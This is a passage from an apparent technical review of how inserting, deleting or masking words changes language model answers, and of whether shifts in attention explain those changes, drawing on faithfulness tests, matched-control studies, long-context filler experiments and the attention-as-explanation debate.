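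Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured unfamiliarity more directly. They edited film reviews and used a small Gemma model to calculate how probable each edited review was. They called an edited review unfamiliar if it was less probable than 99% of the original reviews. The ranges below cover three ways of choosing which words to edit.

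| Edit | Unfamiliar to the instruction-tuned model | Unfamiliar to the model fine-tuned on reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Another model rewrites the words fluently | 1–11% | 0–2% |
| Delete the words | 20–81% | 0–2% |
| Block attention to the words | 63–81% | 0% |
| Use a placeholder token | 93–100% | 0–2% |

By this measure, placeholders were worse than deletions for the instruction-tuned model. This may be partly because the placeholder itself is an improbable token, which need not stop the model from interpreting the rest of the text. The researchers also used special tokens for masked or unknown words, without the explanation that Madsen and colleagues included in their prompt. Still, the results give reason to doubt that a placeholder is neutral. They also suggest that familiarity depends heavily on the model, since almost none of the edits were unfamiliar to the fine-tuned version. The T5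 models in the original counterfactual test had also been trained on a specific task, so broken text may have affected them less than it would a general chat model.

Researchers have continued to use redaction. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) includes explanations in which the model blanks out the words it considers important. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (August 2026), Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues used two faithfulness scores to choose explanations for prompts. One score adapts a different test by Madsen and colleagues and doesn't redact any words, although its prompt still mentions redacted words. The other includes a test in which the model names five keywords and the researchers redact all five together, then one at a time. Each time, the model is supposed to answer that it doesn't have enough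 information.

Redundant cues make this a harsh test. In the prompt, the model's explanation is redacted but the question is intact, so a model that knows the answer can still give it, and this component of the score is then zero. Redacting one word at a time has a similar problem. If either of two keywords is enough to determine the answer, the model can still answer after one is redacted, and its score falls even if it had used both.

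In roughly half of all cases, the two scores disagreed about whether an explanation was faithful. This is weak evidence about redaction because the scores also differ in several other ways, and half is the rate we would expect if one score were decided by a coin toss.

A placeholder can be disruptive even if the model saw it constantly in training. Diffusion language models learn to write by filling in placeholders called mask tokens. In *Masks Can Be Distracting*, Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2026) gave such models 50 worked examples, of which 10 illustrated the rule they needed and 40 were distractions, followed by a question with a one-token answer. Adding mask tokens after the answer's position lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for the base version of LLaDA and by 27 for the version trained to follow instructions. Adding dots instead lowered it by at most 3 and 10 points, respectively.

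The comparison with dots shows that length and repetition were not the main problem. The base model's answer was also more than 40 times as sensitive to small changes in an average mask as in an average ordinary token. Training the models to give the same answer regardless of the number of masks restored much of the lost accuracy. A second model, Dream, was less affected by extra masks, and dots affected it about as much as masks did. Its developers built it from an ordinary left-to-right model, so it may have depended less on masks.

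Piskorz and colleagues added these masks to a complete text instead of replacing words with them, so we can't use their results to measure how much redaction reduces a model's accuracy. The results are better evidence about insertions. The model got far more answers wrong even though every word needed to answer the question was still there and the masks contained no information about it.

### A direct comparison

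No known study tests the guess with a direct comparison. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, come fairly close, because they both added and replaced tokens in small models of different designs. Adding commas between content words made later words easier to predict over distances of 40 to 80 tokens. In a separate experiment, replacing prepositions with line breaks lowered the probability of a later word by an average of 0.088 in one model and 0.012 in another. But the two experiments changed different words in different places, and Dangal and Shakya acknowledge that a line break has its own meaning.

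They also increased the attention that models paid to function words, such as articles and prepositions, by 16% to 24% at short distances. This had no measurable effect on the predictions of GPT-2 or a small Llama model. A fair test of the guess therefore has to show that an edit flipped the answer by changing the attention weights, not just that it changed them.

Such a test could work as follows.

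1. Collect natural sentences that contain an optional word, such as "blue", and similar sentences that don't.
2. Delete the word from the first group and insert it into the second, matching the edits for position, number of tokens and how natural the result sounds.
3. For every flip, run the edited text again while keeping the relative attention among the shared words as it was before the edit. If the old answer returns, the flip depended on redirected attention.
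4. Repeat the third step starting from the other text, since the size of each route can depend on the starting point, and compare the two groups.

If redirected attention were necessary for 10% of flips after insertions and 20% after deletions, the researchers would need about 200 flips of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At the flip rates estimated above, getting 200 flips from insertions would take roughly 4,000 to 8,000 random insertions, which is not many for a small model.

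It would help to add pairs of sentences in which people wrote both versions. Whether the edit in such a pair is an insertion or a deletion depends only on which sentence we read first. If redirected attention were much rarer in these pairs than in either of the other groups, the artificial text would be the likely cause, and researchers would do better to focus on how natural an edit sounds than on whether it adds or removes a word.

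## Comparing an insertion with harmless edits

A researcher who can't look inside a model can still learn from its outputs whether an inserted word affects the prediction more than other words would in the same place, and whether that effect depends on another phrase in the text. Answering either question requires comparing the insertion with further edits.

### Why one edit is not enough

An insertion changes several things at once, including the sentence's length and the positions of later words. Yang and colleagues argue that every edit has this problem. They call an edit a compound treatment, a term from causal inference for a treatment that makes several changes at once.

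The same intended change can also be worded in different ways. A prompt can indicate that a patient is female with the word "female" or just with pronouns, and a model may respond differently to each. Anyone who speaks of "the effect of gender" on a model assumes that the wording makes no difference, because otherwise the effect would have no single value.

Yang and colleagues took 919 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, in which the patient's gender was not clinically relevant. When they swapped the gender words, a model with 8 billion parameters changed its diagnosis in 14.9% of cases. When they instead reworded one sentence without changing the gender, it changed its diagnosis in 14.1% of cases. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), so the gender-swap result alone doesn't show that the model diagnoses men and women differently. A model with 70 billion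 parameters changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the rewording. That difference was significant (p = 0.038), so the larger model may have responded a little to gender itself.

Inserted text can mislead in the same way. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) tested small language models trained on French. Putting French–English vocabulary before English test questions raised scores by 2.33 percentage points, but unrelated text in the same format raised them by 2.60 points, so the vocabulary itself apparently contributed nothing.

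### Matching the control to the edit

Yang and colleagues used two kinds of control edit. The main one was a paraphrase that changed about the same share of tokens as the edit under study. A language model wrote the paraphrases and had up to 50 attempts to get within half a percentage point of that share. The other control added a fixed, irrelevant sentence to the start of the prompt, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment."

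The model changed its answer more often when paraphrases reworded more of the text. On a question about whether patients could manage at home, the rate rose from 6% when 5% of tokens were reworded to 14% when 60% were. If a control changes much less text than the edit under study, the edit will look more influential than it is.

Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCheck*, found that poor matching can reverse a result. They tested whether various systems could tell when two passages no longer fitted together because someone had changed a name in one of them. In the original comparison, the intact version had edits in both passages and the broken version in only one. One classifier preferred the broken version, scoring −0.205 (zero means no preference). Once both versions had edits in both passages, it preferred the intact version, scoring +0.180. Han and colleagues caution that the extra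 edit may have made the text less natural, so the number of edits may not be the whole explanation.

### Measuring the difference

Yang and colleagues compared each edit with its control on five measures. Flip rate is the simplest. Two others, mutual information and the phi coefficient, measure how closely a model's answers before and after an edit agree. All three use only the final answers, whereas the remaining two use the probabilities. If P(k) and Q(k) are the probabilities of answer k before and after the edit, these are the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) and the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD):

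KL(P‖Q) = Σₖ P(k) log(P(k) / Q(k))

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M is the average of P and Q

With base-2 logarithms, JSD ranges from 0, when the predicted probabilities don't change, to 1, like the total variation distance that Siegel and colleagues used. When the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the JSD is about 0.021. When it falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the answer flips but the JSD is only about 0.0003.

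For KL and JSD, every prompt has one value for the edit and one for the control, so the researchers used a t-test to check whether the average difference between them was above zero. The other three measures give one number for a whole dataset. For these, the researchers drew 1,000 new sets of prompts at random from the original ones and counted how often the difference vanished or reversed. They also used a stricter significance threshold where they ran many tests, because some results would otherwise appear significant by chance.

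In simulations with known effect sizes, JSD detected moderate effects reliably, while the measures based on final answers detected them only slightly more often than their false-alarm rate. The difference was greatest where a model nearly always gave the same answer. The smaller model answered "yes" to one medical question in 99 of 100 cases, which leaves little room for the flip rate to change.

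### What remained after the comparison

Yang and colleagues then returned to MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions. Its creators had reported that models' treatment decisions were sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. Yang and colleagues tested two Llama models on three yes-or-no questions. Their edits swapped the gender words, removed them, added uncertain phrases such as "I think", or added colourful language such as exclamations. Across all five measures, they made 120 comparisons between these edits and the matched paraphrases. Only 5 showed a significant difference, all involving colourful language and the smaller model.

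More of the style edits were significant against the fixed sentence, but that control was a poor match because the edits typically changed more than half of the tokens, far more than one added sentence did. Even the paraphrases often changed too little text to match edits this large. This mismatch makes the null results for style more convincing, since the edits had no clear advantage over controls that changed less text, but it somewhat weakens the positive result for colourful language.

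To check whether the method found so little because it was insensitive, the researchers swapped the gender words and asked the models whether the patient was male. The answers flipped in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, far more often than after a paraphrase. When they made the patient one year older, which should not affect the answer, four of the five measures showed no significant effect on the smaller model. The fifth, KL, showed a barely significant effect (p = 0.046).

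The method also detected a bias that many people would expect. Yang and colleagues gave two Qwen models 4,472 biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of "nurse") by about 0.5. This rarely changed the answer, because the log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20 across biographies. In the larger model, the gender swap caused only 0.7 percentage points more flips than a paraphrase. With only 1,724 biographies, the difference in flips was no longer significant for the smaller model (p = 0.093), but the difference in JSD still was (p ≈ 0.00002).

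The 0.5 figure comes from a regression that accounts for the direction of each change, which the other measures ignore. Suppose a gender swap always lowers the log-odds by 1, while a paraphrase is equally likely to raise or lower them by 1. The average size of the change is the same for both, but only the gender swap biases the prediction.

This weakens another of the paper's null results. On DiscrimEval, a benchmark of decisions such as whether to approve a request, describing a person as Black instead of white raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00. None of the 14 demographic changes had a significantly larger effect than paraphrases, but the researchers used only measures that ignore the direction of a shift here because, they say, their regression doesn't fit comparisons with a single reference person very well. We would still need to compare the average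 signed shifts before concluding that the model treats these groups alike.

Yang and colleagues describe their null results as a failure to distinguish an edit from its control, which does not prove that the edit had no effect of its own. With 100 patient descriptions, they could easily have missed small effects. Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning slightly, which would make the controls' effects too large and real effects harder to detect.

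### Controls for an inserted word

The closest control for an inserted word is another word inserted in the same place, with the same part of speech and number of tokens. Both insertions move the later words by the same amount, so those words' changed positions cannot explain any difference between the two results. A paraphrase is a less close control because it replaces existing words and may not make the text longer. A fixed sentence does add text, but usually more than the insertion does and in a different place.

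Suppose we insert various adjectives before "suit" in the hypothesis "A tall person in a suit", where the premise describes a black suit. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Inserted word | Probability of "contradiction" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| blue | 0.80 |
| green | 0.78 |
| black | 0.06 |
| new | 0.14 |

Inserting "new" shows how the model responds to an irrelevant adjective. It adds a detail that the premise doesn't mention, but the right label is neutral with or without it. "Green" should have much the same effect as "blue", but "black" should not, because it agrees with the premise. If the results fit this pattern, we could conclude that the colour conflict mattered. If "new" had also raised the probability to 0.75, the model would probably change its answer after almost any adjective, and we would have little reason to expect "blue" in its explanation.

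The position of an insertion is easy to overlook. Dangal and Shakya compared inserted commas with the same number of random words, but put the random words in random places. They acknowledge that their results therefore partly reflect where they inserted the tokens.

Controls should also go through the same selection as the words under study. Cheah and colleagues generated several candidate insertions for each prompt and kept the one that a language model ranked as most natural, so a control that skipped this step would tend to sound less natural. Atanasova and colleagues used random words as a baseline for the words their editor chose. This baseline is useful, but they did not match the two sets of words for position or length.

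Searching for flips creates a larger problem. Suppose a researcher tries 16 words, keeps the one with the largest effect, and compares it with 40 matched controls. If all 56 words were interchangeable, the chosen word would beat every control 29% of the time (16/56). A word chosen in advance would do so 2.4% of the time (1/41). A fair comparison should therefore include every word the researcher tried, or test the chosen word again in new sentences.

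A model that samples its output at random can give different answers to the same prompt. Researchers can measure this sampling noise by running the unchanged prompt several times. Yang and colleagues drew 10 answers per prompt for each of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model in their MedPerturb experiment. In 14 combinations, the answers to the edited and original prompts differed by more than sampling noise could explain. But in 12 of those 14, no measure showed that the edit had a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase. A researcher who had checked only for sampling noise would have reported many more effects. Some of this gap may arise because the two comparisons used different statistics.

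Small differences between runs can remain even if a model always gives its most probable answer. Han and colleagues found that scores changed when they processed the same texts in different batches, but not when the batches were the same. An insertion makes a text longer and may move it to another batch. Running the original and edited texts in a fixed batch layout is therefore worthwhile, especially when the probabilities are close to 50%.

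### Crossing the insertion with another phrase

Control words can't show whether "blue" works together with "black". For that, we can vary both. In a crossed design, researchers test every combination of two changes and check whether the effect of one depends on the other. If Y(a, b) is the outcome, with a and b equal to 1 when the corresponding change is present and 0 when it isn't, the interaction is what remains of the joint effect after subtracting the separate ones, as in the earlier example of direct and indirect effects:

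Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)

Du (2026), in *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?*, used this design on questions that a model had answered wrongly from retrieved passages. For 600 of them, Du could add a missing passage, delete an irrelevant one, or do both. Adding corrected 197 answers and deleting corrected 53, so both edits together would correct 250 if their effects were additive. The published interaction was 35 answers, or 0.058 of the 600, which implies that both edits together corrected 285. When Du repeated the experiment on 180 questions with sampled answers, the interaction was 0.063, but its 95% interval ran from −0.006 to 0.130, so it may have been zero.

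The average also combined opposite effects. In 89 cases the model needed both edits to get the answer right, while in 52 either edit was enough or the two worked against each other. A study of inserted words should therefore report both the average interaction and how it varies between sentences.

No known study has crossed the insertions of the counterfactual test with other phrases in the input, so the following is a proposal. We insert "blue" or leave it out, and keep the premise's "black suit" or change it to "smart suit". We also repeat the experiment with "new" as the inserted word, because changing the premise is itself an edit that could affect how the model reacts to any insertion. The probabilities of "contradiction", again invented, might be:

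| Inserted word | Premise has "black suit" | Premise has "smart suit" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| blue | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| new | 0.14 | 0.13 |

"Blue" raises the probability by 0.70 when the suit in the premise is black, but by only 0.05 when its colour is unknown. The interaction is 0.65, compared with 0.01 for "new". This would be good evidence that the flip depended on both colours.

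The full table is more informative than the interaction alone. *Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models* (2019) warns that nearly all of an interaction may come from one of the two conditions, and a single number would not show this.

The size of an interaction also depends on whether it is measured in probability or log-odds. Suppose an inserted word and an existing phrase each independently add 2 to the log-odds of an answer. If the log-odds start at −4, the probabilities are about 0.02 with neither, 0.12 with either one and 0.50 with both. That gives an interaction of 0.28 in probability, although there is none in log-odds. In the suit example, the interaction is large on both scales (0.65 in probability and about 3.1 in log-odds), so converting log-odds into probabilities can't explain it.

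We could instead change the colours without removing either word. Combining "black" or "blue" in the premise with "black" or "blue" in the hypothesis gives two matching pairs and two conflicting ones. Each word appears equally often in both kinds of pair, so any effect a colour has on its own cancels out when we compare their averages. If the probability of contradiction were 0.05 and 0.06 for the matching pairs and 0.80 and 0.78 for the conflicting ones, the conflict would raise it by an average of 0.735. Han and colleagues used a similar arrangement with names in two passages.

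### Why an interaction does not reveal the route

An interaction suggests that the model relied on both phrases, but it doesn't suggest that one drew the model's attention to the other. The model might have attended to "black" just as much without "blue", and compared the two colours only after gathering information about both.

The comparison can show an interaction even when the relative attention weights of all the original words stay the same. Suppose a later part of the network receives 1 if "blue" is present and another 1 if "black" is present, and outputs only the amount by which the total exceeds 1. It outputs 1 when both words are present and 0 otherwise, so the interaction is 1.

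Systems without attention also produce interactions. *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?* (2018) tested LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one word at a time and has no attention weights to redirect. In "I know what the guest broke yesterday", the word "what" stands for the missing object of "broke". The researchers used a crossed design, varying whether a sentence had a word like "what" and whether it had a missing object, and measured the probability the networks assigned to the words that followed. The networks had learned that a word like "what" and a missing object belong together.

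On Han and colleagues' crossed measure, which has a maximum of 0.5, 11 systems based on language models scored between 0.308 and 0.484. A short program that only checked whether a name in one passage exactly matched the title of the other scored 0.5. Han and colleagues conclude that a high score shows that a system is sensitive to whether the names match, but does not establish that it reasons from one passage to the other.

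Such combinations are common in ordinary language. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) measured interactions between words in a model that judged the sentiment of text, and found cases of negation and emphasis. In "both inspiring and", for example, "both" strengthened the effect of "inspiring". A model needs to combine words like this to read a sentence correctly, so we can't treat every interaction as a case of redirected attention. Better controls don't solve this problem, since they only show that the inserted words matter more than other words would. Du says that matching the length and position of added text does not establish an internal attention mechanism.

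A small interaction can be more informative. Suppose we suspect that "secretly" shifted a model's attention to the fact that Jordan stayed late. Inserting "secretly" raises the probability of "to take credit" from 0.20 to 0.70 when the text contains "stayed late", and from 0.15 to 0.62 when "worked" replaces that phrase. The insertion has almost the same effect without the late hours, so a shift of attention to them is unlikely to be the main reason for the flip. "Secretly" could still have drawn attention to something else, such as the colleague's report, and we would need to test each such possibility separately.

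The crossed design could also help us judge explanations that fail the counterfactual test. If the effect of "blue" depends strongly on "black", an explanation such as "The suit in the premise is black" would mention something the flip required, even though it omits the inserted word. The explanation the model actually gave was "A man is not a tall person." If "blue" had the same effect after we removed "tall" from the hypothesis, height would have played no part in the change, and the model's explanation of the change would be wrong whether "blue" acted directly or by shifting attention.

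## Measuring attention when text is added

Researchers can't tell from outputs alone whether an inserted word shifted a model's attention, so some have added text to prompts and measured the attention directly. Most were studying why models do worse on long inputs, and they added hundreds or thousands of tokens instead of one or two. Their results still help us judge how much attention the original words lose and whether that loss explains the change in the model's answer.

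### Hiding the added text

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) split short problems into evidence and a question and put irrelevant text between them. The problems covered school mathematics, programming, sums of variables, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. At 30,000 tokens, with essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the evidence and question word for word in 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%.

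The essays might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues also masked the added tokens, hiding them from attention but keeping their positions. The model could then attend only to the evidence and the question, as in the short prompt, but the two were up to 30,000 positions apart. At that distance, accuracy fell by at least 7.9 percentage points for both Llama and Mistral on all four kinds of problem. Llama's programming score fell by 50 points, from 57.3%. They concluded that length alone lowers accuracy.

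Masked tokens receive no attention and pass on no content, so neither attention dilution nor use of their content can explain these losses. The remaining difference is the change in position, which is only a step or so for a single inserted word.

### Neutral text and competing text

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes that conclusion for retrieval, where a model only has to find a fact in its input. Each input contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the code. Liu compared four versions of each input:

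- Short: only the evidence and the question.
- Neutral: visible filler made of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence.
- Competing: statements in the same form as the evidence, about nouns drawn at random from a list of 51.
- Masked: filler hidden from attention, with its positions kept.

The five models had between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, SmolLM, OLMo and Llama families. Liu tested all of them on inputs of 512 to 2,048 tokens and some on inputs of up to 32,768.

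The loss is the natural logarithm of the right code's probability in the short version divided by its probability in the longer one. Its unit is the nat. A loss of one nat means that the probability has fallen by a factor of e, or about 2.7. These are the median losses for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens:

| Added text | Loss in nats | Share of the original probability left |
|---|---|---|
| Visible random numbers | 0.004 | 99.6% |
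| The same numbers, masked | 1.20 | 30% |
| Competing statements | 4.76 | 0.9% |

Most of the damage came from statements that gave the river a different code. At 2,048 tokens, the same model lost 0.03 nats with no such statements, 1.37 with one and 3.45 with six or more. Statements about other nouns made little difference.

However, a rival also makes the question ambiguous. If the input gives two codes for the river in the same form, nothing shows which is right. A model that split its probability evenly between them would lose log 2, or 0.69 nats. With about 50 rivals, the average at 32,768 tokens, it would lose about 3.9 nats. Much of the 4.76-nat loss may therefore be a reasonable response to contradictory text rather than a failure to find the evidence.

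### How well attention predicted the loss

For each model, Liu picked the eight heads that attended most to the evidence in the short version. The attention measure, a*, is the total attention weight from the final token to the evidence, averaged over these heads. Across models, a* was between 0.51 and 0.77 in the short version and between 0.17 and 0.31 with competing text.

Liu then fitted straight lines to measure how much of the variance in loss each measure explained. Across 126,473 trials, the logarithm of 1/a* explained 35% to 58%, depending on the model, while the logarithm of length explained 2% to 8%. The lengths ranged only from 512 to 2,048 tokens, which limited how much length could explain. But between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, attention still explained about a third of the variance in two models, compared with 2% or 3% for length.

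In inputs without a rival code, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the loss. The losses there were small, so there was less to explain, but these inputs are more like most single-word insertions, which don't supply a competing answer.

The relation also has a threshold. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until a* fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. Other models had different thresholds. An insertion may therefore draw a lot of attention away from a decisive phrase without changing the answer, while a smaller shift may change the answer if attention to the phrase was already close to the threshold.

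Liu measured attention without manipulating it, and describes the findings as "predictive, not causal". Any attention weight that the evidence loses must go somewhere else, and a rival code is an obvious place. A low a* may therefore mean that the model is making little use of the evidence, or that it is using the rival's content to answer. We would expect attention to predict the loss in either case.

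### Why masking hurt when visible text did not

In Liu's retrieval task, at 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly 96% to 99% of the time with visible neutral filler and 48% to 54% of the time with masked filler. Distance alone can't explain the difference, because the evidence was equally far from the question in both cases.

Liu's explanation is that masking leaves long gaps between positions, which models never encounter in training. This is plausible, although Liu didn't test it by training a model on such gaps. If it is right, masking doesn't isolate the effect of length, because it also makes the input unfamiliar. The mask tokens that confused diffusion models were unfamiliar in a different way, since those models could attend to them.

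Masking did lower accuracy on MMLU when Liu repeated that part of the earlier study. With 30,000 masked tokens, a Llama model and a Qwen model lost 11 to 18 percentage points. But Liu had no visible neutral filler for MMLU beyond about 4,000 tokens, so we can't tell how much of this loss came from the gap.

Results with whitespace complicate the argument. Du and colleagues put up to 30,000 unmasked spaces before the evidence, which stayed right next to the question, yet accuracy fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. In Liu's own MMLU test at 4,096 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with neutral text, 53.9% with masked text and 36.0% with whitespace.

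Long runs of spaces may hurt performance because they are unusual, which would also make them a poor control. But neither study rules out an effect of length on reasoning, since a model can find a code in a long text and still reason less well from it. The effect also varies between models. With 30,000 spaces between the evidence and the question, GPT-4o lost 1 point on MMLU and 7 on school mathematics.

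Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, found signs of both effects. They kept inputs at a fixed length and replaced easy filler with passages that were relevant to the question but didn't contain the answer. Accuracy usually fell most steeply when they replaced the first 10% of the filler. On one set of questions at 128,000 tokens, replacing that 10% accounted for 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total drop in accuracy.

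They also measured attention scores in the heads that a Llama model uses to retrieve information. Tokens in the easy filler scored 5.83 lower on average than tokens in the relevant passages. The softmax turns this difference into a ratio of e^5.83, so each relevant token received about 340 times as much attention as an easy one. If relevant passages make up 10% of the filler and easy text makes up the rest, the relevant passages receive about 97% of the attention that goes to filler.

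But when Gao and colleagues shortened inputs from 131,000 to 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose by nearly the same amount whether they removed relevant passages or random ones. Which passages they removed mattered only when almost no relevant ones were left. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that extra length always has little effect on retrieval accuracy.

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, always used 20 passages and kept their total length nearly constant. One passage contained the answer, and the other 19 were strong competitors. These competitors reduced the share of exactly correct answers from Phi-2, a small model, from 52.5% to 24.5%. Replacing 15 of them with less relevant passages raised the share to 30.5%. Four strong competitors remained, so we can't attribute the rest of the loss to length. The researchers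 recorded only outputs, so we can't tell whether the competitors drew attention away or supplied wrong answers.

### One irrelevant sentence

An experiment in *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the counterfactual test, because some of the additions were only a few words long. In one example, a model had to complete "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful." in front lowered the pre-softmax score of "Berlin" by 1.1. A longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3, and the single word "Calculator." lowered it by 0.2.

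The researchers looked for heads that attended to the irrelevant text and supported the right answer less than they had before it was added. In these heads, the added text's values mostly raised the scores of words related to that text. On average, those values had almost no direct effect on the right answer's score, which fell because the words of the question contributed less.

In the earlier algebra, these heads' support for "Berlin" fell because the old words had smaller weights or changed values, not because of the first sum, which contains the inserted words' values. This is some of the best evidence that added text can weaken an answer without directly contributing anything against it. But Kukreja and colleagues chose these heads because their support for the answer had fallen, so the result doesn't show how common such heads are. It also doesn't separate dilution from a change in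 the old words' relative weights.

As a control, the researchers compared the irrelevant sentence with matched filler. The sentence still promoted its own words more than the filler did, but the difference in support for the right answer shrank considerably. This suggests that much of the effect was not specific to the irrelevant sentence, and that having more text in front of the question may account for a good part of the loss.

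Kukreja and colleagues then blocked attention from the final token to the irrelevant text in about ten heads per model. This recovered 57% of the lost accuracy, averaged over four other tasks. Blocking removes the added text's content and also reverses the dilution, because the attention that went to the added text returns to the other words. When they separated these two changes, removing the content was the main reason support for the irrelevant words fell, while returning the attention increased the head's direct support for the right answer.

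However, attention from the final token explained only part of the effect. Blocking it in every head of the middle layers raised the right answer's score by at most 0.17, while restoring those heads' original outputs recovered 41% to 90% of the lost score. The irrelevant text must also have affected those outputs less directly, for example through the question's words or earlier layers.

### What an attention weight shows

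Well before these experiments, researchers were arguing about whether attention weights explain predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mostly tested LSTMs with one attention layer on top. They reasoned that if the weights explained a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

Attention weights did not generally match how sensitive the output was to each word, and changing the weights did not generally change the prediction. On film reviews, the correlation between the weights and sensitivity was about 0.37, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Shuffling the weights among the words often barely changed the output. A search also found very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative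 ones emphasised "was", but the prediction was the same.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that an alternative explanation doesn't make the original one false. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new attention weights separately for each text, without using the part of the network that computes them. Choosing weights this way didn't show that any trained model would produce them.

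They proposed four tests:

1. Replace the learned weights with equal ones. On a news task, the model's F1 score, which combines two kinds of error and has a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. The learned weights were hardly needed there, so the task says little about whether they explain anything.
2. Train the same model from several random starting points, to see how much the weights vary anyway. On one medical task they varied a lot for some texts, which made the alternative weights look less remarkable.
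3. Use the weights to guide a simpler network that sees each word without its context. On film reviews, the original weights gave a score of 0.905, compared with 0.863 for equal weights.
4. Train a whole model to make the same predictions with different weights. This worked, but on film reviews those weights scored only 0.700 as guides for the simpler network.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that learned attention weights contain meaningful information about which words matter, but conceded that researchers should hesitate to treat those weights as the one true account of a prediction. The papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest.

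The shuffling experiment is the most useful part of the debate for our question, because it changed the attention weights while keeping the words' vectors fixed. Liu's study did not do this. Shuffling had small effects, which shows that attention can change a lot without flipping an answer. But the LSTM had already mixed information from neighbouring words into each vector, so which vector received the weight may not have mattered much. In simpler networks without this mixing, attention agreed much better with the other measures of importance. A transformer starts with unmixed words and mixes them over many layers, so the result may apply better to its later layers than to its first.

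More recent manipulations also call for caution. Gao and colleagues sharpened the softmax throughout a model, which should have favored the passage containing the answer, but accuracy fell. They suggest that the change disrupted computations the model had learned with the ordinary softmax. When Dangal and Shakya increased attention to function words in OPT-1.3B, predictions improved at some short distances and got worse at some longer ones, with almost no net effect. They confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, so the results at longer distances are harder to interpret.

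*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommends finding which input words mattered with methods designed to measure that, rather than with attention. This is good advice for ranking words, but a ranking doesn't show whether an inserted word changed the prediction directly or by shifting the model's attention.

### Large weights on small values

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) takes account of values as well as weights by measuring the length of each word's weighted vector, ‖αf(x)‖, where α is the attention weight and f(x) is the word's value after the head's final transformation. A word with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 2 contributes 0.2, which is more than the 0.06 contributed by a word with a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 0.1.

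They applied this to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Commas, full stops and the markers that separate passages received very large attention weights but generally contributed little. For the separators, the correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so larger weights tended to be offset by shorter vectors. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06.

An inserted token that attracts a lot of attention may therefore affect the prediction mainly by reducing the attention on other tokens, as the empty word did in the earlier example. A researcher who looked only at the attention weights might wrongly conclude that the model was using the token's content.

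Rarer words had longer vectors in BERT (the correlation with frequency rank was 0.75), although their attention weights were not noticeably larger. If T5 behaves similarly, a random insertion such as "ardently" may contribute more to the model's computation than its attention weight suggests. Vector length is still an incomplete measure, because a long vector may point in a direction unrelated to the answer.

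### From long texts to one adjective

The losses in long inputs are weak evidence of how often one adjective redirects attention. If a decisive phrase has 60% of a head's attention and an inserted word takes 5% of the total, dilution lowers the phrase's share to 57%. To lower it to 35%, the threshold for one of Liu's models, the inserted word would have to take about 42% of the attention. The threshold may be quite different for another model or task, but dilution by one ordinary word seems unlikely to explain many flips unless the prediction was already close.

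Competition between similar content is more relevant. In the suit example, "blue" conflicts with "black" somewhat as one code for the river conflicts with another. But "blue" changes the right answer, whereas a second code makes the original answer uncertain. If the model gives "black" less attention after the insertion, that may be part of a correct comparison. The model may instead give "black" more attention, which would count as an improvement under Liu's measure even though the model no longer gives the old answer.

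The result also depends on which token's attention we measure. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found heads in small Pythia models that attend from an ambiguous noun, such as "lamb", to the word before it that settles its meaning, such as "marinated". Similar heads could carry information about "blue" into the vector at "suit". If the final token then attended more to "suit", it would look as if "blue" had shifted attention to a word already in the text, when the final token was actually getting the colour information from that word's vector.

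## Two edits traced inside a network: a repeated name and a negation

To find out whether a shift of attention caused an answer, researchers have to change the signals that control attention and see whether the answer changes. They have done this in detail for two kinds of edit, repeating a name and inserting "not". In both cases, a word affects the answer by changing how much the model attends to other words, but the evidence is much clearer for the repeated name.

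### How a second "John" leads to "Mary"

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". If we change the second "John" to "Mary", it should end with "John". The repeated name determines the answer, which is the other name.

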